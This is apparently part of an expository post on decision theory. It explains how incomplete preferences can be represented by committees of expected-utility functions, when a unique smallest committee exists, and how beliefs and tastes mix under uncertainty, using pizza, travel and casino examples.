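Their own method keeps all the objectives but writes them in terms of fewer quantities. For pizza committees, these quantities are the chances a and b. Each member's objective is a weighted sum of a and b, so a program needs to track only two numbers for each lottery, however many members there are.

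### Recovering the end members from answers

Since only the smallest and largest t affect preferences, an observer should be able to find them by asking questions. Consider a lottery that gives both toppings with chance x and plain otherwise. Every member values it at x, while member t values a sure pepperoni pizza at t and a sure mushroom pizza at 1 − t. The lottery is therefore at least as good as pepperoni exactly when x is at least the largest t, and at least as good as mushroom exactly when x is at least 1 minus the smallest t.

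For the committee {0.2, 0.7}, the lottery becomes at least as good as pepperoni at x = 0.7 and at least as good as mushroom at x = 0.8. The observer can infer that the largest t is 0.7 and the smallest is 0.2. Comparing the lottery with pepperoni alone would have been enough, because pepperoni is at least as good as the lottery up to x = 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.7, the agent ranks neither of the two above the other. The answers would be the same for {0.2, 0.5, 0.7}.

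In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) uses the same kind of comparison for any option, with the best outcome in place of "both toppings" and the worst in place of "plain". An option is at least as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability x and the worst otherwise exactly when every compatible utility function values the option at x or more.

Karni and Vierø use sums of money instead of the lottery. They measure how incomplete someone's attitude to a risky prospect is by the range of certain amounts that the person ranks neither above nor below it. For prospects with little variance, the range's width is approximately half the variance times the gap between the most and the least risk-averse member, so here too the extreme members determine the result. They also design payment schemes that give people an incentive to reveal the range truthfully. Rudloff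 and Ulus (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*, extend the idea to payoffs in several goods or currencies. Because an agent with incomplete preferences may find no certain payoff exactly as good as a risky one, they compute the set of certain payoffs that are at least as good and the set of those that are at most as good.

The pizza method relies on the example's assumption that a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom is exactly as good as a coin toss between both toppings and plain, which is why a member's values for pepperoni and mushroom add up to 1. Without this assumption, committees with different preferences can have the same thresholds. Suppose one member gives pepperoni 0.2 and mushroom 0.3, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.8, with plain still at 0 and both toppings at 1. The four thresholds are the same as for {0.2, 0.7}: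 pepperoni is unranked against the lottery for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.7, and mushroom for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.8. But both members value mushroom above pepperoni, so the new committee prefers mushroom, while {0.2, 0.7} leaves the pair unranked. The thresholds show the range of values for each topping, but not which values belong to the same member.

An observer can check the assumption with the coin tosses. In the new committee, one member values the toss between pepperoni and mushroom at 0.25 and the other values it at 0.75, so the agent does not rank it against the toss between both toppings and plain. If the assumption held, the agent would be indifferent between the two tosses. The small-improvement test can distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking.

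### When the answers are few or unreliable

An observer usually can't locate the thresholds exactly by asking a finite list of questions. Suppose the committee is {0.25, 0.68} and the observer asks the agent to compare pepperoni with the lottery at x = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The agent prefers pepperoni at 0.1 and 0.2, prefers the lottery from 0.7 upwards, and reports no ranking from 0.3 to 0.6. The smallest t must be at least 0.2 and below 0.3, and the largest must be above 0.6 and at most 0.7. More questions would narrow these intervals but wouldn't reveal whether the committee has other members with thresholds between the smallest and the largest.

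The observer needs the reports of no ranking as well as the preferences. The preferences alone show only that every t lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and an agent with a complete preference and a single committee member at 0.5 would fit them just as well. More generally, Nau showed that when finitely many preferences imply all the rest, the compatible utilities form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. But if the record is unfinished, the corners may be there only because some questions were not asked. Danan and colleagues make a similar point about people whose preferences are complete but only partly known to the analyst.

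Aryal suggests measuring the remaining uncertainty by the solid angle of the cone of compatible utilities, which shrinks or stays the same with each new preference. The angle depends on the choice of axes and units for the space of utilities, so it is hard to compare between problems.

Forced choices make matters worse, because the agent must pick even between options it doesn't rank. *Incomplete risk attitudes and random choice behavior* (Karni, 2021) models choices between unranked lotteries as random. Suppose the agent with members 0.25 and 0.68 has to choose between pepperoni and the lottery at x = 0.65, and picks the lottery with probability 0.9. The chance that it picks the lottery ten times in a row is about 35%. An observer who treated this as a preference would conclude that the largest t is at most 0.65, and would make the unranked range too narrow.

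Inconsistent choices are also ambiguous. Suppose the agent picks the lottery at x = 0.4 but pepperoni at x = 0.6. If both choices express preferences, every t must be at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, so no committee can represent them. One of the choices may have been a mistake, or both may have been arbitrary, because this agent doesn't rank the two options when x is between 0.25 and 0.68.

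## When there is a unique smallest committee

If we remove redundant members from a finite committee one at a time, we eventually reach a committee in which every member is needed. From {0.2, 0.5, 0.9} we always reach {0.2, 0.9}. For some other committees, the order of removal affects which members remain, and even how many. The order doesn't matter if some change would raise every member's expected utility. If the committee is infinite, there may always be another redundant member to remove.

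### When every member can gain at once

Suppose that a finite committee has no constant members and that some change raises every member's expected utility. We can rescale each member so that its gain from this change is exactly 1, and then add a constant so that one chosen outcome has utility 0. Every function v in the utility cone is a weighted sum of the rescaled members plus a constant,

v = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

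with no negative weights. Constants gain nothing from the change, so v gains w₁ + … + wₙ. This total is positive unless v is constant. The opposite function, −v, would lose the same amount, so the cone can't contain both v and −v unless v is constant.

If we rescale v in the same way as the members, its weights add up to 1 and c is zero, so v is a weighted average of the members. The rescaled functions in the cone therefore form a polytope. Its corners are the extreme members, because a corner is never a weighted average of other points in the polytope. Any other finite committee for the same preference has the same cone, by the uniqueness theorem, so its rescaled members lie in the same polytope. Each corner must be a weighted average of these members, so it must be one of them.

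So every finite committee for the preference contains all the extreme members, up to positive affine rescaling. The extreme members are also enough to represent the preference, because every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and they therefore form the unique smallest committee. *Elementary vectors and conformal sums in polyhedral geometry* (2015) gives the general result that if a cone has finitely many generators and contains no line, its extreme rays belong to every set that generates it.

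In the pizza example, replacing a plain pizza with one that has both toppings gives every member a gain of 1. The polytope is the interval from the smallest t to the largest, and its corners are the two endpoints. The smallest committee for Wentworth's agent is therefore {0, 1}. An infinite committee, such as the set of all t strictly between 0 and 1, need not include the corners.

More corners are possible if the values of pepperoni and mushroom need not add up to 1. Each member is then a pair of values, one for pepperoni and one for mushroom, with plain still at 0 and both toppings at 1. The members (0.2, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.8) are the corners of a square, so all four belong to the smallest committee. The point in the middle, (0.45, 0.55), is an equal mixture of either pair of opposite corners. So even when preferences determine the smallest committee, they may not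 determine how a redundant member is made up of the others.

The preference alone determines whether some change benefits everyone. Such a change requires lotteries p and q such that p remains strictly better than q after any small enough alteration to either. For the committee {0, 1}, a pizza with both toppings and a plain pizza are such a pair. The agent also strictly prefers both toppings to pepperoni alone, but that ranking does not survive small alterations, because member 1 gains nothing from the added mushrooms. If we replace the pizza with both toppings by a 99% chance of it and a 1% chance of plain, member 1 prefers the pepperoni pizza and the pair becomes unranked.

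Danan and colleagues, who study how to combine different people's preferences, call a condition of this kind "minimal agreement". It is a weak requirement. A couple dividing a fixed $100 fails it if each cares only about the expected size of their own share, since one can gain only what the other loses. But they meet it if they could also end up with no money, because both would be better off with an equal split than with nothing.

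A drawback of the smallest committee is that, when preferences are incomplete, each extreme member is indifferent to some change that the agent strictly prefers, as member 0 is to adding pepperoni to a mushroom pizza. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, pointed out that if a preference satisfies the continuity axiom and has both strict rankings and unranked pairs, any compact committee for it, and so any finite one, includes at least one member like this. The members with t strictly between 0 and 1 all share the agent's strict preferences, but they form an infinite committee from which we can remove any single member. Requiring every member to respect the agent's strict preferences therefore rules out the smallest committee in this example.

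### Opposed members

If no change benefits every member of a finite committee, then by Gordan's theorem, a result related to Farkas's lemma, some non-negative weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the members constant. Any member with a positive weight has its opposite in the cone, because the weighted sum of the other members is a positive multiple of that opposite, plus a constant.

Suppose a traveller ranks no two different lotteries over holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. One committee that represents this preference has the members (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where the numbers are the utilities of the three cities in that order. Each member ranks one city above the other two, which it ranks equally. One lottery is at least as good as another for every member only if it makes no city less likely. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it then makes no city more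 likely either, so the two lotteries are the same.

Another committee for the same traveller has four members: (2, 1, 0), (−2, −1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The first two are opposites, so they allow only changes in which twice the change for Amsterdam plus the change for Bangkok is zero. The other two allow only changes that are equal for Amsterdam and Bangkok. Together these conditions rule out any change.

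Neither committee has a redundant member. For each member, the table gives a change that the others would accept if that member left.

| Member removed | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Amsterdam | Bangkok |
| (0, 1, 0) | Bangkok | Cardiff |
| (0, 0, 1) | Cardiff | Amsterdam |
| (2, 1, 0) | Coin toss: Amsterdam or Bangkok | Cardiff |
| (−2, −1, 0) | Cardiff | Coin toss: Amsterdam or Bangkok |
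| (1, −1, 0) | Coin toss: Amsterdam or Cardiff | Bangkok |
| (−1, 1, 0) | Bangkok | Coin toss: Amsterdam or Cardiff |

The committees also have no member in common, even after rescaling, because every member of the committee of three is indifferent between two cities, while every member of the committee of four ranks all three strictly. If we combined all seven members into one committee, we could get back either original committee by removing redundant members, depending on which ones we removed first. Every non-constant utility function over the three cities belongs to some committee of three for this traveller, so the traveller's preferences give no reason to include or exclude any particular member.

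The possible sizes follow from a theorem that Chandler Davis published in 1954. A positive basis of a space is a set of vectors whose non-negative weighted sums fill the space, but no longer do if we remove any vector. Davis proved that a positive basis of a d-dimensional space has at least d + 1 and at most 2d vectors, as Mondal, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *The geometry and classification of positive frames*. For an agent that ranks no two different lotteries, d is the number of outcomes minus one, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change how it ranks lotteries. A committee without redundant members therefore has 3 or 4 members when there are 3 outcomes, and can have anything from 11 to 20 when there are 11.

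The lower bound holds because each member's opposite is a sum of the other members. If we remove one member, we can therefore still produce every function from the rest, as long as we allow negative weights. This takes at least d members, so the full committee has at least d + 1.

Davis's proof of the upper bound was technical. Audet (2010) gave a shorter one in *A Short Proof on the Cardinality of Maximal Positive Bases*, and Mayer and von der Warth (2024) gave another in *An algorithm for minimum cardinality generators of cones*. Mayer and von der Warth start with d linearly independent members v₁ to v_d, meaning that none of them is a sum of the others, even with negative weights. Since the cone is the whole space, the remaining members must have some non-negative weighted sum that equals

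m = −(λ₁v₁ + … + λ_d v_d),

with every λ positive. From m and the d members we can build any function. We first write the function as a sum of the d members, possibly with negative weights. Then we add a large multiple of m and cancel it with extra weight on the d members, which makes all their weights positive.

A remaining member with zero weight in m is therefore redundant. If there were more than d remaining members, they would be linearly dependent, and we could shift weight among them, without changing m, until one member's weight reached zero, making that member redundant. So a committee without redundant members has at most d remaining members and at most 2d members in total.

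*Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) attributes to Davis and to McKinney (1962) the result that a positive basis with 2d vectors consists of d pairs, each containing a vector and a negative multiple of it. Committees of the largest size, such as the committee of four, have this form.

Opposed members also limit what we can infer about the rest of a committee. Suppose one member cares only about having pepperoni on the pizza, a second cares only about not having it, and a third cares only about having mushrooms. An agent with this committee accepts a change exactly when the chance of pepperoni stays the same and the chance of mushrooms doesn't fall. The agent's preferences would be the same if the third member liked both toppings equally, or liked mushrooms and hated pepperoni, because the first two members already veto every change in the chance of pepperoni.

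Mayer and von der Warth showed that every finitely generated cone splits in this way into a part made of opposed functions and a part without any. Committees without redundant members all have the same number of members outside the opposed part, but inside it one committee can have up to twice as many as another. A committee without redundant members is therefore at most twice as large as the smallest one.

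Their algorithm finds a smallest committee quickly. It first removes redundant members and identifies the remaining members whose opposites are in the cone. From these opposed members, it selects a linearly independent set that can produce the others using weights of either sign. It then replaces the unselected opposed members with one new member, the negative of the sum of the selected ones. In the traveller's committee of four, the algorithm could select (2, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which add up to (3, 0, 0), so the new member would be (−3, 0, 0). This member was in neither of the earlier committees.

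Opposed members prevent uniqueness except when the committee reduces to a single opposed pair, like the couple dividing a fixed sum. In that case, no other committee without redundant members represents the same preference, apart from rescalings. If there is any further independent member, we can replace some of the members as in the examples above.

### Infinitely many extreme members

A finite committee whose members can all gain at once never needs more than two members when there are three outcomes, but there is no limit when there are four. Hare and Song (2015) proved the geometric version in *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets*, using vectors (x, y, 1) where (x, y) lies on a circle. No point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it, so none of these vectors is a non-negative weighted sum of the others, however many there are.

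The pizza example has the same structure, with both toppings fixed at 1 and the values of pepperoni and mushroom as x and y. Consider the committee of all members whose pairs of values lie in a disc with centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.4. If a change adds P to the probability of pepperoni, M to that of mushroom and B to that of both toppings, with plain making up the difference, the agent accepts it exactly when

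B + 0.5(P + M) ≥ 0.4√(P² + M²).

The left side is the gain of the member at the centre. The right side is the largest amount by which any other member's gain falls short of the central member's gain.

Every point on the rim of the disc is an extreme member, but we can remove any one of them and still represent the preference. If a change lowers the expected utility of the removed member, it also lowers that of members close enough to it on the rim, and they veto the change. By the same reasoning, any set of rim points that comes arbitrarily close to every point on the rim represents the preference. One such set is the points whose angles are a rational number of degrees. We can remove any single point from that set too, since the remaining points still come arbitrarily close to every point on the rim.

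Every other committee for this preference has the same problem. After rescaling, some of its members must be arbitrarily close to each rim point. Otherwise, the committee would wrongly accept a change that only members near that point would veto. This remains true after we remove any one member, so every member of every committee is redundant on its own, although we can't remove them all. Therefore, no smallest committee exists.

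Problems arise when extreme members are crowded together. Suppose the extreme members are the rim points at 90°, 45°, 30°, 22.5° and so on, dividing 90° by each whole number in turn, together with their limit at 0°. Each point in the sequence is needed, because no other extreme member is arbitrarily close to it. The limit point is redundant, so the unique smallest version of this committee consists of the infinitely many points in the sequence. More generally, suppose there are finitely many outcomes and some pair stays strictly ranked after any small enough alteration. Then a committee without redundant members consists of exactly those extreme members that have no others arbitrarily close to them, so there is at most one such committee, and there may be none.

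A finite committee can closely approximate the disc. If we keep only a hundred evenly spaced rim points, no change that all hundred accept can lower an omitted member's expected utility by more than 0.0003, on a scale where plain is 0 and both toppings is 1. With twelve points, the limit is about 0.02.

No finite set of answers could show that the agent needs an infinite committee. Suppose an observer asks, for each pair in a finite list, whether the first lottery is at least as good as the second. For each "no", choose one member of the disc that ranks the first lottery below the second. The chosen members form a finite committee that gives the same answers to the whole list, because whenever every member of the disc ranks the first lottery at least as high as the second, the chosen members do too.

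### Infinitely many outcomes

There may be no extreme members when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are sums of money from $0 to $100. An agent considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when, for every sum, the first gives at least as high a chance of winning more than that sum. Economists call this ranking first-order stochastic dominance. The utility functions compatible with it are those that never decrease as the sum increases.

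If all prizes are whole dollars, the smallest committee has 100 members. The first gives utility 1 to any prize of at least $1 and 0 to anything less, the next does the same for $2, and so on up to $100. Any non-decreasing function is a weighted sum of these members plus a constant, where each member's weight is how much the function rises at that member's threshold. The size of the smallest committee depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If prizes can be any whole number of cents, it has 10,000 members.

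When the prize can be any amount in the range, the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok provides a committee of continuous functions. This excludes the threshold members, because their utilities jump. A continuous non-decreasing function is extreme only if it is constant. For example, a member that values money at its face value is the sum of one that cares only about the first $50 and one that cares only about money beyond that. Each of these splits again, and so does every other member. No member is indispensable, because the other members can always supply its parts, at least as limits.

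Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok also considered agents that strictly prefer a lottery to any other that it strictly dominates, but may rank other pairs too. Such an agent has a committee of non-decreasing functions. For any two sums of money, at least one member assigns the larger sum a strictly higher utility, but no single member has to do so for every pair of sums.

If we allow utilities that jump, the committee can again include the threshold members, one for each sum below $100, and each is extreme. But we can still remove any one of them without affecting the preference. For example, if a change lowers the chance of winning more than $37, it also lowers the chance of winning more than some slightly larger sum, so it lowers another member's expected utility too.

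An infinite set of outcomes doesn't always cause this problem. Suppose prizes are whole dollars with no upper limit and each lottery has finitely many possible prizes, a case that Leonetti's theorem covers. The committee needs one threshold member for each whole number of dollars. Without the member for $37, for instance, the agent would be indifferent between $36 and $37.

### The finiteness axiom

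With finitely many outcomes, an additional axiom can exclude preferences like the one represented by the disc. The axiom comes from *A Model of Procedural Decision Making in the Presence of Risk* (Dubra and Ok, 2002), which models a person who starts with a core of preferences and derives others by a procedure based on the independence axiom. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes the core as the comparisons whose answers the person knows intuitively. Dubra and Ok showed that a set of utility functions represents the resulting preferences.

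According to Danan and colleagues, Dubra and Ok's finiteness axiom characterises the preferences whose improvement cone is polyhedral, that is, generated by finitely many changes. By a standard theorem about cones, the utility cone also has finitely many generators, so the preference has a finite committee. Conversely, any preference with a finite committee satisfies the axiom. The committee {1/3, 2/3} satisfies it, since three comparisons determine all its preferences. The disc does not, because no finite list of comparisons implies all the others.

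The axiom alone doesn't make the smallest committee unique. The traveller who ranks no two different lotteries satisfies it, because the improvement cone contains only the zero change, but has infinitely many committees of three. If some change also benefits every member, there is a unique smallest committee with finitely many members. Danan and colleagues use similar conditions to ensure that each of a society's utility functions is exactly a weighted sum of individual ones plus a constant, not just a limit of such sums. Either condition is enough for this.

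Even a unique smallest committee can be very large. Wets and Witzgall warned in *Algorithms for Frames and Lineality Spaces of Cones* (1967) that a moderate number of linear inequalities can produce a huge number of corners. Suppose an agent considers ten dishes and compares each with lotteries between the best meal, with utility 1, and the worst, with utility 0. It ranks every dish above a 20% chance of the best meal and below a 70% chance. If all its other preferences follow from these twenty comparisons, each dish can have any utility from 0.2 to 0.7, independently of the others. An extreme member gives each dish either 0.2 or 0.7, so the smallest committee has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, members.

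## Preferences over certain outcomes only

A finite committee often has a unique smallest version because the agent's preferences over lotteries reflect the relative sizes of each member's gains. The agent in *Why Subagents?* compares only pizzas that it will receive for certain, and such comparisons determine much less about the committee.

### Only the order of a member's utilities matters

With sure outcomes, option x is at least as good as option y exactly when every member gives x at least as high a utility as y. This depends only on how each member orders the options, so we can apply any strictly increasing transformation to each member's utilities, even a different one for each member, without changing the committee's ranking. For example, taking the square roots of member 2/3's utilities changes its values for mushroom and pepperoni from 0.33 and 0.67 to about 0.58 and 0.82, while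 plain stays at 0 and both toppings at 1. The member still orders the four pizzas the same way.

We can also add any function that gives x at least as high a number as y whenever the agent considers x at least as good as y. As in Aryal's construction, the set of all such functions, including those outside the utility cone, is the largest that represents the agent's ranking. A smaller set of these functions represents the same ranking provided that, whenever x is not at least as good as y, some function in the set gives x a lower number than y.

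*The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2022) has an example that shows how different an added function can be from the existing ones. A casino owner wants games whose outcomes are hard to predict. For games with three possible outcomes, two utility functions represent the owner's preference. One is higher when the most likely outcome has a lower probability, and the other is higher when the two most likely outcomes have a lower total probability. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in game A, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in game B. The most likely outcome is less probable in B, but the two most likely have a lower total in A, so the owner ranks neither game above the other. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, respects the owner's ranking, so it can be added to the two functions without changing the preference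 they represent. But it is not a weighted sum of them, and on its own it ranks B above A.

### Every ranking has a committee

Preferences over lotteries need independence and continuity to have a committee of utility functions, but much weaker conditions are enough for an ordinal theory, which uses only the order of utilities. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, gave each option a list of numbers, one for each member, and found continuous representations for preferences that are not too incomplete. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the requirements are surprisingly weak unless the committee has to be finite. They showed, for example, that every reflexive and transitive preference has a committee.

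The ranking can be represented by a set of functions, one for each option x. The function for x gives 1 to every option at least as good as x and 0 to all the others. It respects the ranking because the ranking is transitive. If some option y is not at least as good as x, the function for x gives y a 0 and x a 1, so the functions do not all rank y at least as high as x.

For the four pizzas, the function built from pepperoni gives 1 to pepperoni and to both toppings, so it is member 1. The function built from mushroom is member 0. The function built from plain is constant, and the one built from both toppings gives 1 only to the pizza with both toppings. These last two are redundant, and removing them leaves Wentworth's committee {0, 1}.

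The construction provides an infinite committee even when one good has absolute priority, as for a diner who considers pepperoni only when the amounts of mushroom are equal. This preference is complete, but no single utility function represents it if any amounts are possible. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, uses it as an example of a preference that has no finite committee. Because the preference is complete, the members of a finite committee could never disagree, so their sum would be a utility function for the diner.

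### Two committees for the same four pizzas

Member t prefers mushroom to pepperoni if t is below 1/2, and pepperoni to mushroom if t is above 1/2. Any committee with at least one member on each side of 1/2 therefore leaves the two toppings unranked. Such a committee also prefers both toppings to either one alone, and either one to plain, just as Wentworth's agent does. So {0, 1}, {1/3, 2/3} and {0.49, 0.51} all rank the four pizzas the same way. Committees formed from members with t between 0 and 1 produce only six rankings of the sure pizzas in total.

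Two of these committees come from Wentworth's post. Before introducing the committee {0, 1}, the post describes "weak" utility functions, which agree with all the agent's preferences but also rank the pairs that the agent doesn't. To find one, Wentworth lists the options so that each comes after every worse option, and uses each option's position as its utility. One such list gives plain 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. Dividing these numbers by 3 gives member 1/3. The post mentions that we could just as easily swap pepperoni and mushroom, which gives member 2/3.

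Wentworth finds weak utility functions unsatisfactory because each one treats the missing preference as a hidden one. But two of them together form the committee {1/3, 2/3}, which has no hidden preference either. Both of its utility functions give positive weight to both toppings and differ only in which topping gets more. In {0, 1}, each function gives weight to only one topping. Both committees fit the agent's ranking of the four pizzas.

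No strictly increasing transformation turns member 0 into member 1/3, because member 0 assigns the same value to mushroom and both toppings, and a transformation can't break a tie. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, break such ties by adding a positive multiple of a function that assigns a higher value to whichever option the agent strictly prefers. For instance, adding twice member 1/2 to member 0 gives plain 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, which is member 1/3 in different units. The same addition turns member 1 into member 2/3. Candeal breaks ties by using the other members in turn. Member 0 ties plain with pepperoni and mushroom with both toppings, and member 1 assigns a higher value to the pizza with pepperoni in each pair. This gives the same order as member 1/3.

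Breaking the ties is useful in practice because, if every member preserves the agent's strict preferences, the option that any one member ranks highest is never worse, in the agent's view, than another available option. Maximizing member 0 doesn't guarantee this, since it could mean choosing mushroom when both toppings are available.

With lotteries, a finite committee can't have this property if the agent has both strict preferences and unranked pairs. Alcantud and colleagues proved a similar result for continuous utilities when the options form a connected space, such as all possible amounts of two goods. Suppose an agent accepts a change exactly when it reduces neither the amount of mushroom nor the amount of pepperoni. One member can measure the mushroom and the other the pepperoni, but then each is indifferent to gains in the other good. If each member instead gives the other good 1%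 as much weight as its own, both will accept losing 1 gram of mushroom to gain 200 grams of pepperoni, which the agent rejects. With a smaller percentage, the same problem arises for a larger gain. Alcantud and colleagues therefore use every positive rational multiple, which makes the committee infinite.

### A lottery that separates the two committees

An observer can distinguish {0, 1} from {1/3, 2/3} by asking how the agent compares a guaranteed pepperoni pizza to an 80% chance of a pizza with both toppings and a 20% chance of a plain one.

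| Option | Member 0 | Member 1/3 | Member 2/3 | Member 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% both toppings, 20% plain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pepperoni | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The committee {1/3, 2/3} strictly prefers the lottery to pepperoni, while {0, 1} does not rank the two. A lottery with a 50% chance of both toppings would not distinguish the committees, because neither would rank it against pepperoni.

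The question is informative because each member's answer depends on the sizes of gains, specifically on whether the step from plain to pepperoni is worth more than 80% of the step from plain to both toppings. A strictly increasing transformation can change the answer. If we take the square roots of member 2/3's utilities, it still ranks the four pizzas in the same order, but it now values pepperoni at 0.82 and vetoes the trade for the lottery.

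### Smallest committees with no member in common

For lotteries, a finite committee has a unique smallest version if some change benefits every member. With sure outcomes, this condition isn't enough. Suppose a traveller compares only sure trips and leaves Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff unranked. For a committee of two to represent this preference, its members must disagree about every pair of cities, so one member's order must be the reverse of the other's. Neither can have a tie, because the other member would then decide that pair alone. The six strict orders of three cities form three such pairs, so three different committees of two represent the same preference.

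| One member, best first | The other member, best first |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam |
| Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok | Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam |
| Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff | Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok |

Each row is a smallest committee, and no order appears in more than one row. The city that both members rank second is Bangkok in the first committee, Cardiff in the next and Amsterdam in the last, so we can't tell from the traveller's ranking which city is the compromise. Now suppose the traveller could also stay at home and considers this worse than any trip. Every member then ranks home last, but there are still three smallest committees.

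The committee of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) represents a traveller who ranks no two different lotteries. It also represents the ranking of sure trips, and it still has no redundant member. So removing redundant members one at a time can leave a committee of three even though a committee of two exists. The minimum number of members is called the order dimension. It is 2 for the pizzas, 3 for a ranking of six options that Candeal describes, and infinite for some rankings of infinitely many options.

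### When only one pair of orders fits

Some incomplete rankings without ties have only one pair of strict orders that represents them. *Asymptotic enumeration of two-dimensional posets* (El-Zahar and Sauer, 1988) characterised these rankings for finite sets of options, and *Hereditary classes of ordered sets of width at most two* (Pouzet and Zaguia, 2021) extended the result to infinite sets.

In the test, a line joins every two options that the agent leaves unranked. Two options belong to the same cluster if a chain of lines connects them. For the pair of orders to be unique, at most one cluster can contain more than one option. A block is a smaller set of options within that cluster that are all better than, all worse than or all unranked against each option in the rest of the cluster. The agent must also rank every two options within a block.

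The pizza ranking passes the test because its only line joins pepperoni and mushroom, and a cluster of two has no blocks except single options. The unique pair is the orders of members 1/3 and 2/3, although many different utilities share those orders. The ranking of the three cities fails the test. Amsterdam and Bangkok form a block because Cardiff is unranked against both, but the agent doesn't rank Amsterdam and Bangkok against each other.

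A ranking with two larger clusters fails to determine a unique committee for a different reason. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to both tea and coffee, but doesn't rank the two pizzas against each other or the two drinks against each other. In one committee, one member prefers mushroom and tea, and another prefers pepperoni and coffee. In a second committee, one member prefers mushroom and coffee, and another prefers pepperoni and tea. Both committees give the same ranking, so it doesn't determine which tastes belong to the same member.

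Preferences over lotteries can also distinguish the two committees. Suppose each member assigns 0 to its less preferred drink, 1 to its preferred drink, 2 to its less preferred pizza and 3 to its preferred pizza. The agent compares a coin toss between tea and pepperoni with a coin toss between coffee and mushroom. If the committee pairs mushroom with tea, both members value both tosses at 1.5, so the agent is indifferent. If it pairs mushroom with coffee, one member values the first toss at 1 and the second at 2, while the other does the reverse, so the agent leaves them unranked.

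When several pairs of orders fit, we can find them all by splitting the options into nested blocks, a procedure called modular decomposition. *Twin-width one* (2025) describes this result in terms of graphs.

Winkler (1991), in *Random Orders of Dimension 2*, calculated how often the pair is unique. Suppose we choose two strict orders of the same options at random and keep only the comparisons on which they agree. As the number of options grows, the probability that these comparisons determine the two orders approaches 1/e, or about 37%. Almost all the failures come from "twin pairs", two options that are adjacent in both orders but ranked oppositely. Swapping the twins in both orders leaves the shared comparisons unchanged, but in a long list it almost always produces a different committee. On average there is about one twin pair, however long the list is. Each additional twin pair usually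 doubles the number of committees that fit, so a ranking with three twin pairs typically has eight committees.

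## Members who differ in beliefs as well as goals

In the examples so far, the probabilities are known, so members can disagree only about what they want. If the result of a choice depends on an uncertain event, such as rain tomorrow, they can also disagree about how likely that event is. The theorem about utility cones still applies, but the cone now combines beliefs with goals. To separate them, we have to make an assumption about tastes, which we can't confirm from the agent's preferences.

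### Why beliefs and tastes are hard to separate

An act assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world. For example, an act might give apples if it rains and a coin toss between apples and bread if it stays dry. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced this framework in 1963. Each member now has a probability p(s) for every state s as well as a utility u(x) for every outcome x. If f(s, x) is the chance that act f gives outcome x in state s, the member's expected utility is

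Σ f(s, x)p(s)u(x),

summed over all states and outcomes.

The probability and the utility appear only as a product, so we can write v(s, x) for p(s)u(x) and treat each combination of a state and an outcome, such as apples in rain, as a single outcome. The results about cones then carry over, except that we can now add a different constant to v in each state without changing any preference, because an act's chances add up to 1 within each state.

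Utility can also depend on the state, as for someone who values an umbrella more in rain than in dry weather. Then v(s, x) = p(s)u(s, x). A member whose utilities are the same in every state is a probability-utility pair, or a pair for short.

State-dependent utility makes even a single agent's beliefs ambiguous. Suppose an agent with complete preferences values a basket of food at 0.8 if it comes only in rain, and at 0.2 if it comes only in dry weather. The agent may think that rain is 80% likely and the basket is worth 1 in any weather, or that rain is 50% likely and the basket is worth 1.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather. Probability times utility is the same in both cases, so the agent's preferences are the same too. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, point out that we can replace the probability p with any other probability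 q that is positive for the same states, if we multiply the utilities in each such state s by p(s)/q(s).

Anscombe and Aumann added a state-independence axiom, which requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state that matters to it. For complete preferences, this guarantees that exactly one of the possible explanations has the same utilities in every state, but it doesn't rule out the others. The agent who cares four times as much about food in rain prefers the basket to nothing in both kinds of weather, so it satisfies the axiom. Nau therefore calls the usual choice of explanation arbitrary and untestable, and Seidenfeld and colleagues do not claim that the pairs in their theory are the agent's real beliefs and values.

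### Apples and bread

An example committee has two members, each a pair of a probability and a utility function. The apple member thinks rain is 80% likely and values only apples. The bread member thinks rain is 20% likely and values only bread. Both give utility 0 to nothing and 1 to a basket with both foods. The table shows the products v(s, x) for each member and for an equal mixture of the two.

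| State and outcome | Apple member | Bread member | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples in rain | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bread in rain | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Basket in rain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Apples in dry weather | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bread in dry weather | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Basket in dry weather | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

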